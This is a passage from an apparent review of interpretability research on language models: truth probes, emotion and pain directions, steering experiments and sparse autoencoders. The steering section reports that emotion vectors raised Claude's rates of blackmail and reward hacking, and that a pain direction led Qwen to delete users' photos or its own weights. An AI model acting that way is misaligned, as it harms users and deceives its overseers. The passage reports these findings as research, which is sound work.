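The text classifier scores 0.00 in the last row because its formula still tests whether the first number is larger, which now gives the wrong answer every time. The probe on Llama-2-13B makes nearly the same mistake, so it probably learned the order of the numbers from the "larger than" statements. The text classifier trained on plain statements about cities scores below chance because it memorised city-country pairs, which recur in the negated set with the opposite label.

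Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain both a truth feature and a feature for close association, such as that between Beijing and China. A probe trained only on statements without negation can't separate the two. Adding negated statements to the training data makes association useless for predicting truth, so the probe has to rely on the truth feature. Marks and Tegmark also argue that larger models represent truth more abstractly. The fall from 0.75 to 0.37 on negated cities doesn't fit this claim. The rise from 0.07 to 0.55 does, although 0.55 is barely better than guessing.

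Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Later work shows that the choice of layer matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements. The early layers may therefore represent whether the terms of a statement belong together, and the effect of "not" may only appear later.

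Probes' failures on negated statements may also come from the language models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on these statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" If a model ignores "not", a probe that also ignores it may describe the model accurately.

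A truth direction could have a statistical origin. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer Transformer on artificial text that grouped true statements with other true statements and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later, it began to separate true from false along a linear direction, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. As with the circle of months, a statistical origin doesn't prevent the direction from representing truth, but this result suggests that the direction might partly track how reliable the surrounding text is.

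### Looking for truth without labels

Labels tell a probe what people believe, which may differ from what a language model has learned. Burns and colleagues therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another, and looks for a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities. The two outputs should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. For each question, the method minimises

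[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties other than knowledge also satisfy this condition. If h is any yes-or-no property of the questions, with values 1 and 0, then setting p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h makes the first term zero, because the outputs add up to 1, and the second zero, because one of the outputs is 0. A probe that detects whether a question mentions a cat could therefore satisfy the condition as well as one that detects the right answer. The proof does not show that a linear probe could express every such property, or that training would find it.

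Their experiments show that it can happen. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, about the sentiment of film reviews and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other methods that use no labels, principal component analysis and clustering, fell to 50% on sentiment. Principal component analysis and clustering mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes. CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights sometimes found different properties.

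When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted Alice's opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

The reviews' sentiment was still visible in Chinchilla's activations, though less prominent than the added words. The experiments are therefore evidence against the search methods, not against the existence of a truth direction. They also illustrate non-identifiability, since several properties satisfy the condition equally well. Training on labelled statements avoids this problem, but the probe can still learn any feature that matches the labels, as the number comparisons show.

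### What a user's words give away

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. They took the results as evidence that Llama builds an internal model of its user. Their "reading" probes use activations recorded after a prompt that asks about the user. Their "control" probes, which they also used to steer Llama, use activations from the end of the user's message. Garg trained text classifiers on the same conversations.

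| Attribute | Always guessing the most common class | Text classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes are within the text classifier's margin of error, and all four control probes score slightly below the classifier. This is because Chen, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the text was meant to reveal it. The classifiers did about as well when Garg gave them only the user's side of the conversation. Some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote the text, since classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored only 0.76 to 0.90 on Llama-2-Chat's.

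These results don't refute the claim that Llama-2-Chat models its users. Someone who guesses a person's age from a remark about retirement also relies on wording, but still forms a belief about the person. A network with a detailed model of the user and one that only detects telltale words would both score about 0.95 here, because the text classifier is already within 8 percentage points of a perfect score.

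Conversations would be more informative if they revealed the attribute only through a combination of facts, without words usually associated with that attribute. It would be easier to train the activation probes on one model's conversations and test them on the other's. If the probes lost much less accuracy than the text classifiers, they would probably be relying on something more general than style. Steering experiments could provide separate evidence by testing whether changing the activations changes how the model treats the user.

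### Test sets in which words mislead

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's activations represent what a request requires before the model begins to answer. Each request has three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in the world. They trained probes and text classifiers on 1,600 requests and built a test set in which the obvious words suggest the wrong label.

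The misleading set has 220 requests. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many it lists. The phrase "current stock" suggests that the answer has to be looked up, but it is already in the request. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each method got all three labels right.

| Method | Main test | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
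| Words and letter sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Probes on four language models | 92.5 to 94.8 | 58.2 to 62.3 |

E5 is a small pretrained network that turns a sentence into a single vector, so it is more than a word-count baseline. The probes beat the best of these three methods by 7 to 9 points on the main test and by 20 to 24 points on the misleading requests. The wider lead is evidence that the activations contain more than the cues these baselines use. But the probes' own scores fell by more than 30 points on the misleading requests, so much of their success on the main test probably depended on similar cues.

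When the misleading words in a request concerned whether it changes anything, the probe for Llama 3.1 got that label right 97% of the time, compared with 73% for outside information and 67% for processing. The first label is also the most closely tied to wording. Choo and colleagues define it by the literal verb, so "find a hotel" changes nothing even if the user plans to book one, and the probe may only need to recognise the verb. They did not test whether the models use any of this information when choosing tools.

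For some properties, the text classifier is hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and transferred them to a 3-billion-parameter one, using a linear map between the two models' activations fitted on unlabelled texts. They compared the transferred probes with a TF-IDF classifier on the usual test sets and on two harder versions. One version leaves out every text containing any of the 50 words most useful to the TF-IDF classifier, and the other balances the vocabulary of positive and negative examples. Each cell gives the AUC of the text classifier, then that of the probe.

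| Property | Usual test | Without the 50 cue words | Balanced vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 / 0.951 | 0.751 / 0.969 | 0.706 / 0.852 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 / 0.966 | 0.702 / 0.944 | 0.831 / 0.969 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 / 0.934 | No positive examples left | 0.828 / 0.778 |
| Content moderation | 0.867 / 0.836 | 0.784 / 0.907 | 0.725 / 0.767 |

The probe's clearest success is on sentiment. Lee and Kondor attribute this to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The text classifier did better than the probe at detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and it kept its lead even with balanced vocabulary. Every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 cue words. The transfer explains part of the probe's deficit on the usual test, but the original probe on the larger Qwen model also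 scored only 0.974. A high score on this test set is therefore poor evidence that a network represents the idea of a jailbreak.

Removing the words a classifier relies on most is bound to lower its accuracy, and Choo and colleagues likewise selected their requests for misleading words. On such tests, a wider gap between the probe and the classifier is therefore less informative than the probe's own accuracy. By that measure, the sentiment probe holds up very well, the toxicity probe loses some accuracy when the vocabulary is balanced, and the probes of Choo and colleagues lose a great deal.

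Two other comparisons also have mixed implications. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than a probe on new datasets. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to identify the type of each step in a model's written reasoning. The probes beat text classifiers overall, but the text classifiers were slightly better at identifying steps that split a problem into parts, because those steps contained stock phrases.

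### Word overlap inside the network

A probe can find a meaning-related direction in activations that mostly reflect wording. To measure how much wording matters overall, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used groups of three sentences:

- Original: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- Paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
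- Distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If distances were random, it would pass a third of the time.

Llama and Gemma models failed often at every depth, though the later layers did better, especially in models trained to follow instructions. Networks trained to compare meanings almost always passed when the distractor named a different person or place, but they struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation, as "outside" does here. Failures were most common around the middle layers, where a linear probe also had the most trouble identifying individual tokens. Word overlap can therefore affect the distances between sentences even where the words are harder to recover.

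However, distance is a crude measure of meaning. It adds up the differences along all directions, so a direction that separates "inside" from "outside" may have little effect on the total and still be easy for a probe or a later layer to use. The failures show that wording strongly influences overall similarity, which matters for tools that rely on that similarity. BERTScore, for example, rates a summary by comparing its activations with those of a reference summary. In 64% of cases, it rated the correct summary no higher than a text that was not a summary but had been written to overlap in wording.

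Rizwan and colleagues also found that wording affects what a model outputs. They edited a model's weights to change single facts, then tested it on prompts about unrelated facts. Its most likely next token changed for 57% of prompts worded like the edited one and for 49% of prompts worded differently. The difference is modest, and it reflects how an edit spreads through the weights, which may not be how the unedited model processes meaning.

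## Emotion and pain in language models

People can describe an emotion in many different words. Static word vectors already link "funeral" with grief, so for claims about emotions they are a harder baseline to beat than a classifier that only counts words. Two studies made such claims in 2026, one about emotions and one about pain, and Barenholtz repeated parts of both with static vectors.

### How researchers build the directions

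Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, such as an athlete who doesn't make the team. The vector for emotion e is

v(e) = μ(e) − μ

where μ(e) is the average activation over that emotion's stories, from the 50th token onward, and μ is the average over all the emotions. Every emotion has the same topics, so the subtraction removes most of what the activations contain about the topic. Sofroniew and colleagues also ran neutral dialogues through Claude, found the main components that made up half the variance of those activations, and removed them from every vector.

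They interpret each vector as encoding "the broad concept of a particular emotion". The main pattern across the 171 vectors is valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and the second is arousal, or how agitated it is. For 45 emotions, the correlations with human ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. To prevent the vectors from merely detecting emotion words, they told Claude to write the stories without the emotion's name or direct synonyms, and to convey the feeling through actions, sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

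Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They wrote 200 short descriptions that end with "I feel:" and recorded the activations at the colon. Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, as in "The knife slices into my finger." The other half are controls that describe fear, other negative emotions, bad states of the world, painless bodily sensations or neutral facts. To get the pain direction, they removed the controls' main components, then subtracted the average activation for all the controls from the average for pain.

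Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the models represent pain distinctly from related negative states. To guard against a word-level explanation, they used two versions of the sentences, one with a rigid template in which only one or two key words change and one in more natural language. They also included sentences that describe injuries but state that the person feels no pain. These "numb" sentences scored well below the painful ones in every model, though above the other controls.

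### Separating pain with word vectors

Barenholtz built the pain direction from the same sentences, using the average of each sentence's word vectors instead of activations. The table gives the AUC on held-out sentences. The surface-word scores come from an independent review, which concluded that the separation was not lexical.

| Test | Best surface-word classifier | Static vectors | Language models |
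|---|---|---|---|
| Pain against controls, natural sentences | 0.73 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain against controls, template sentences | 0.67 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |

Static vectors thus recover much of the separation. They also give the numb sentences much lower scores than the painful ones. An average of word vectors can't apply "no" to "pain", so the lower scores must come from differences in vocabulary. A low score on the numb sentences is not evidence that a language model has understood the negation.

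The static vectors did much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences. Their direction built from natural sentences had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, and the one built from template sentences hardly separated the two. In all 25 language models, both directions separated pain from intense pleasure. This difference is better evidence for the models than their lead in the table, because it suggests that the static direction partly measures emotional intensity and that the models' directions do so less.

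### Why the overlap between pain and fear varies

Tagliabue and colleagues originally argued that the direction is specific to pain because its cosine with the fear direction was low (0.12). But this number depends on the baseline subtracted to compute each direction. They subtracted the average of all the controls to get the pain direction, but only the neutral sentences to get the fear direction. Since the controls include fear and other unpleasant states, subtracting them removes much of what pain and fear have in common.

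An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose each kind of sentence has three values, for unpleasantness, pain and threat. Pain is (1, 1, 0), fear is (1, 0, 1), the other two negative controls are (1, 0, 0), and the neutral sentences and painless sensations are (0, 0, 0). The average of the five controls is (0.6, 0, 0.2). Subtracting the neutral sentences from pain and fear leaves both unchanged, and their cosine is 0.5. Subtracting the average of the controls from pain instead gives (0.4, 1, −0.2), and its cosine with fear is only 0.13.

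| Subtracted from pain | Subtracted from fear | Invented example | Language models | Static vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All controls | Neutral sentences | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Neutral sentences | Neutral sentences | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| All controls | All controls | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |

Tagliabue and colleagues reported the alternative calculations themselves in a later version of their paper. The second row shows that pain and fear share a large component, as expected of two unpleasant states. The last row shows that little overlap remains after removing what the controls have in common. Both findings are correct, but Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors, so neither requires a network that processes sentences.

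The choice of controls also affects comparisons with other emotions. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), the pain direction of Llama-3.1-8B is, surprisingly, closer to joy (cosine 0.24) than to anger (0.16). The controls contain angry sentences but no joyful ones, so subtracting them removes overlap with anger and leaves overlap with joy.

### Emotions without their names

A story written without a particular word can still contain the words that usually accompany it. In one of the original study's stories about desperation, a man faces arrest, he has lost his job, and his wife has left him. The story never uses "desperate", but a reader could still infer a good deal about how the man probably feels from "arrest", "job" and "wife", either directly or by looking those words up in a table of word associations.

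Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their original stories, so Barenholtz ran a conceptual replication on stories that Ogunlana had generated with a small Qwen model and the same prompt. Of the 1,300 generated texts, 493 were excluded, nearly all because they named an emotion. The remaining texts included 709 stories about 12 emotions. Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion from averaged word vectors and tested it on topics not used to build it.

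The static vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one. Barenholtz also built directions without using any stories, by subtracting the average vector for the other eleven emotion names from the vector for the emotion's name. These still achieved an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. The banned word's vector can therefore identify stories that omit the word, because it lies close to the vectors of the words that remain.

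Stories written to a prompt may be unusually rich in such words, so Barenholtz repeated the test on Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. About a quarter of the comments contained an emotion word or a synonym, and removing them lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

These results weaken the case that the ban controls for word associations. They don't show how much of Claude's performance the associations explain, because no one has compared Claude and static vectors on the same stories.

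### What Gemma's layers add

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) makes that kind of comparison within one model. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories following the original design and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. As a baseline, Hollowell built emotion vectors from Gemma's token embeddings alone. The table gives the correlations of the first two principal components with human ratings of valence and arousal.

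| Rating | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma's embeddings | Gemma, layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Much of the structure is already present in the embeddings, before any layer has processed the stories. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared", for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.96 in the embeddings and 0.99 at layer 31. Valence improves with depth, but arousal changes most, and Hollowell concludes that the network "has to build arousal for itself".

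That goes a little too far, because the test only checks whether arousal matches the second main component. The embeddings could contain arousal in a mixture of weaker components. Hollowell cites Hollis and colleagues, who recovered human ratings of emotional words by fitting a formula to static vectors, although arousal was not among the main components. The safer conclusion is that Gemma's layers make arousal a more prominent difference between emotions. A network needs to read words in context to do this, but it may still be combining word associations.

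The arousal result is also fragile. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median correlation fell to 0.43, and in Gemma's earlier layers arousal often matched a different component. For these reasons Hollowell counts valence, but not arousal, as replicated.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found that the stories matter too. They tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on stories by each. The correlation for valence peaked between 0.72 and 0.83 in every combination. For arousal, it reached 0.41 to 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with those by Apertus, whichever model read them. Some of what looks like a model's representation of arousal therefore depends on how the writer conveyed it.

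Hollowell also looked at where in ordinary documents each emotion vector responds most strongly. For 53% of the 171 vectors, the peak fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word. A passage from a combustion engine patent was among the strongest for both "desperate" and "surprised". The signal was much clearer when the responses were averaged over a whole story, and each vector distinguished stories about its own emotion from ordinary text. In documents that contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6% of the time, so the vectors do not simply detect the name.

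### Who is in pain

A concept of pain should distinguish someone who is hurt from someone who hears about it. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted, threatened or manipulated the model. In others, the user described being ill, grieving or abused. Just before the model's reply, they measured each conversation's position on the pain direction, in standard deviations from the average conversation. Conversations with hostility towards the model averaged 0.43, those about the user's suffering −0.60, and neutral ones −0.35.

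After Barenholtz's reruns, Tagliabue and colleagues tried static vectors on these conversations. The gap between hostility and the user's suffering was 1.03 in the language models, but ranged from −0.44 to 0.30 across four sets of word vectors. The static vectors also failed to distinguish speakers in single sentences. Changing painful sentences from first person to third lowered the average score from 0.84 to −0.07 in the language models, but raised it from 0.72 to 1.02 with one set of GloVe vectors.

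They conclude that statistical correlations between words can't explain these properties. The results rule out averages of fixed vectors, but a richer account of word associations that tracked word order might do better.

A more direct test kept most of the wording but changed the target, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Scores fell by 0.45 on average, about half of the original rise above neutral conversations. So the direction depends partly on who is insulted, and partly on the harsh wording or the unpleasantness of the conversation.

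The direction may track whether the next speaker has been hurt, and probably doesn't track harm to the model in particular. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant was hostile and the user was about to reply, the gap hardly changed. It also didn't shrink when they told the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. Tracking harm to the next speaker would also explain why first-person sentences ending in "I feel:" score higher than third-person ones. This is still more abstract than a list of painful words. It would help a language model predict text, since people who have just been hurt tend to say different things from people who haven't.

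Users' descriptions of physical pain, such as a broken arm or a kidney stone, scored lowest of all 21 kinds of conversation, below casual chat, which fits the name "pain" poorly. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that bodily pain matters less to a system without a body. But the hostile conversations also differ from the others in content, and a direction that partly tracks hostility would produce the same ranking.

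### Changing one number

Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude's emotion vectors with a message in which a user says they have taken some amount of the painkiller Tylenol, feel great and want help getting more. Only the number of milligrams changed between versions. Averaged word vectors can't pass this test, because the average hardly moves when one number in a long message changes, and the vector for "9,000" doesn't contain the fact that 9,000 mg of this drug is dangerous. Claude's emotion vectors responded to the dose before Claude had written any of its reply.

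*From Stories to Features* (2026) reproduced the Tylenol result with three open models of 8 to 9 billion weights. It also tested ibuprofen and cough syrup, and varied a step count to check whether larger numbers have an effect by themselves.

To respond to the dose, a model has to combine the number with the drug. This is much closer to a concept than anything the stories show, because only the number changes between prompts. But a direction that tracked medical danger would respond the same way as one that tracked fear. The model may also have read many texts that mention that dose alongside liver failure. Describing the dose as eighteen 500 mg tablets would test for this association, because the total would never appear in the prompt.

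### What steering changes

Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. Static vectors can't be tested this way, because a table of vectors has no behaviour to change. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with emotion vectors, its preferences changed, and its rates of blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) rose.

This shows that the directions can affect decisions as well as word choice, but not how they do so. The vector for "guilty" directly raises the probability of words like "guilt", "conscience" and "shame", and a model that has begun to write like a desperate character may go on to do what desperate characters do in stories. Even then, the model would be using a concept of desperation to predict how such a character behaves.

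Tagliabue and colleagues steered all 25 models with the pain direction while the models continued prompts made of a neutral sentence, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, followed by "I feel:". As the steering got stronger, the models moved from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and finally to repetition or nonsense. Vocabulary explains part of this, because the direction from the natural sentences promotes words like "worthless" and "shame". But the direction from the template sentences also mostly produced statements about worthlessness or being overwhelmed, which is harder to explain by vocabulary because that direction promotes words like "burning" and "excruciating".

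They then gave Qwen 2.5 models a choice between two buttons, after fine-tuning the models not to routinely deny having feelings. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the first button, in percent. The random, fear and sadness directions had the same length as the pain direction.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
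| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |

The model's accuracy on factual questions didn't change, so the pain direction's effect was not just the result of general damage to the model. In a further test, at most five of 100 random directions matched the pain direction's effect on any of four such choices, so its effect on these decisions is unusual.

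However, that effect is not what one would expect of pain. A creature in pain tries to end it, but steering made the model less likely to press a free button labelled as relieving its pain (56%, compared with 86% without steering). When asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful one as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. This looks more like a tendency to select the harmful option than a preference for it. The effect also depends on a narrow range of doses. At half the dose most choices barely changed, and at one and a half times the dose they depended on which button came first.

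Steering also can't show that a model uses the direction in normal operation. Without steering, the model chose the harmful button in none of 560 cases where users insulted it, even though such conversations raise its activations along the pain direction. Removing the direction changed how only one of the 25 models replied to hostile users. That result is weak evidence against use, since the models had shown no distress that could disappear. Even so, the claim in the subtitle of *The Pain Axis* that language models act on their representation of harm rests mainly on steering experiments.

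In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model uses. They found directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. A probe given only a tweet's scores on these directions classified it as positive or negative with 89% accuracy for one model and 91% for the other. They then removed part of the emotion directions from the activations and compared the damage with that from removing random directions, adjusting the amount removed so that both changed the activations equally.

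On tweets, removing emotion lowered the two models' accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random removal did. On film reviews, the extra drop was about 0.6 points for both models and was not statistically significant. The matched removal leaves some emotional information in place, so the results don't establish how well the models would do without any. They do show that high probe accuracy can occur alongside a small specific effect on the model's own answers. Even on tweets, the effect might come from general positive or negative sentiment that the emotions share.

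### Decoding a feeling and having one

None of these experiments tests whether a language model feels anything. A table of word vectors, which nobody thinks can suffer, separates descriptions of pain from controls with an AUC of about 0.87, so this separation does not show that a model feels pain. Sofroniew and colleagues call their vectors "functional emotions" because the vectors affect behaviour, and do not claim that Claude has subjective experiences. Tagliabue and colleagues say they have not shown that their pain direction is conscious. The direction might represent a concept of pain, which a model can use to describe a character or itself without being in pain.

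A successful baseline also doesn't show that a model has no feelings. Barenholtz's reruns show only that decoding is poor evidence of feelings, because it would succeed whether or not the model had them. A model's own statements don't settle the question either. The Qwen model that Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned denied having feelings in all eight replies before fine-tuning and in none of eight afterwards, so its answer depended on training. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* added pain directions while models worked on tasks and found that the models did not report the injected state. This is evidence that the directions don't produce a state the models can recognise and describe, but an unreported state could still exist.

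## Sparse autoencoder features: random networks, random directions and cue words

The researchers who looked for latitude, truth or pain chose the concept first and then searched the activations for it. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the features come first. The SAE breaks activations into tens of thousands of candidate features without using labels, and people or language models then try to work out what each one stands for. Researchers don't have to guess in advance what the network represents, but they also have no correct answers to check the features against. They judge SAEs by indirect scores instead, and several studies have tested how well something meaningless would score.

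### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has activations. It gives each feature a direction and adds together the few directions that apply to the current token. An SAE tries to recover these directions. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x and computes

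z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry for each feature, and the function f sets most entries to zero. This first step, the encoder, decides which features are active and how strongly. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, which are the columns of W_dec. There are often 16 to 64 times as many features as activations. In the standard version, training minimises

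E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop this penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

An SAE has far too many features for people to label by hand, so language models do most of the work:

1. Collect the passages in which a feature is most active.
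2. Ask a language model to describe what activates the feature.
3. Give a language model the description and a set of test passages, and ask where the feature is active.
4. Score the answers.

The last two steps vary. In "detection" scoring, the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In an older, more compute-intensive method, the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values.

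All these scores measure how well a short description predicts a feature's activity. A feature that responds only to the word "papers" can therefore score as well as one that responds to any mention of written documents.

### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared five versions of each model.

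| Version | Weights in the layers | Vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | Random but fixed |
| Fully re-randomised | Noise with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random but fixed |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same kind of noise | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | New random vector at every occurrence |

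A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote and tested descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while those of the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. The gap in interpretability was wider for the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

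The noise control shows that the score can detect a complete lack of structure. But every other version gives each token a fixed vector, and random layers largely preserve which inputs are the same, so an SAE can still find features for single words. In a fully re-randomised model, for example, one feature in layer 20 was most active on "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone who read only the descriptions might conclude that a random network had a concept of authority.

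The score is also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on a Pythia model with a billion weights, using only twice as many features as activations and four active features at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse than the normal SAEs but got similar interpretability scores.

Random networks may add sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random network, one built from sparse features and the other plain noise. The outputs for noise were almost as easy to encode with few features as the outputs for the sparse data. Heap and colleagues leave open how much this effect contributes to the results for language models.

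### Token entropy

To see whether the features differed in kind, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. They took the passages that activate a feature most, calculated the share of its total activation that falls on each token, and computed the entropy of those shares. Latent semantic analysis also uses entropy, to measure how widely a word is spread over passages.

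A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to "papers", "essay", "thesis" and "report" has an entropy of 2 bits.

In the trained models, token entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers contain more abstract features. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Token entropy distinguishes trained from random networks in the later layers, where the interpretability score often does not.

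High entropy isn't enough to show abstraction, since the noise control had high entropy in every layer, with features that responded to many unrelated tokens. Comparing each feature's entropy with its interpretability score is more informative. In the random versions of the largest model, features with higher entropy tended to have lower interpretability scores. The trained model also had features that scored high on both, meaning they responded to many different tokens and a short description still predicted when they would respond.

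Even these features might only reflect word associations. Heap and colleagues did not test this possibility with static word vectors, and they describe their entropy measure as preliminary.

### Where random networks score lower

Heap and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which random networks did clearly worse. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer Transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from chess games when the network was trained. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts are rare and correspond to particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare.

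Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, report an even larger difference with a method that involves no SAE. They look only at whether each activation is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they take up to 50 example tokens and score each activation by

(1 + |p − q|) / 2

where p is the share of the concept's tokens for which the activation is positive, and q is the share for all other tokens. A concept counts as found if at least one activation scores 0.75, as it would if it were positive for 80% of animals and 30% of other tokens. In the trained models, the method found nearly all of 175 concepts. With random weights, it found none in a Qwen model, none in a Gemma model and 11 in a Mistral model.

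This result is compatible with those of Heap and colleagues because this test requires different words to share a pattern, which happens only by chance with random codes. A random network can much more easily do well on a score that accepts any describable pattern, including a single word.

However, a trained model can beat the random network here without using context. When Nalagatla and colleagues applied their method to the trained token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, it still found all 175 concepts in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training may therefore have contributed only word associations.

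### How many true features an SAE recovers

Comparison with a random network shows whether the scores depend on what the network learned. A separate question is whether they depend on what the SAE learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began by testing this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data.

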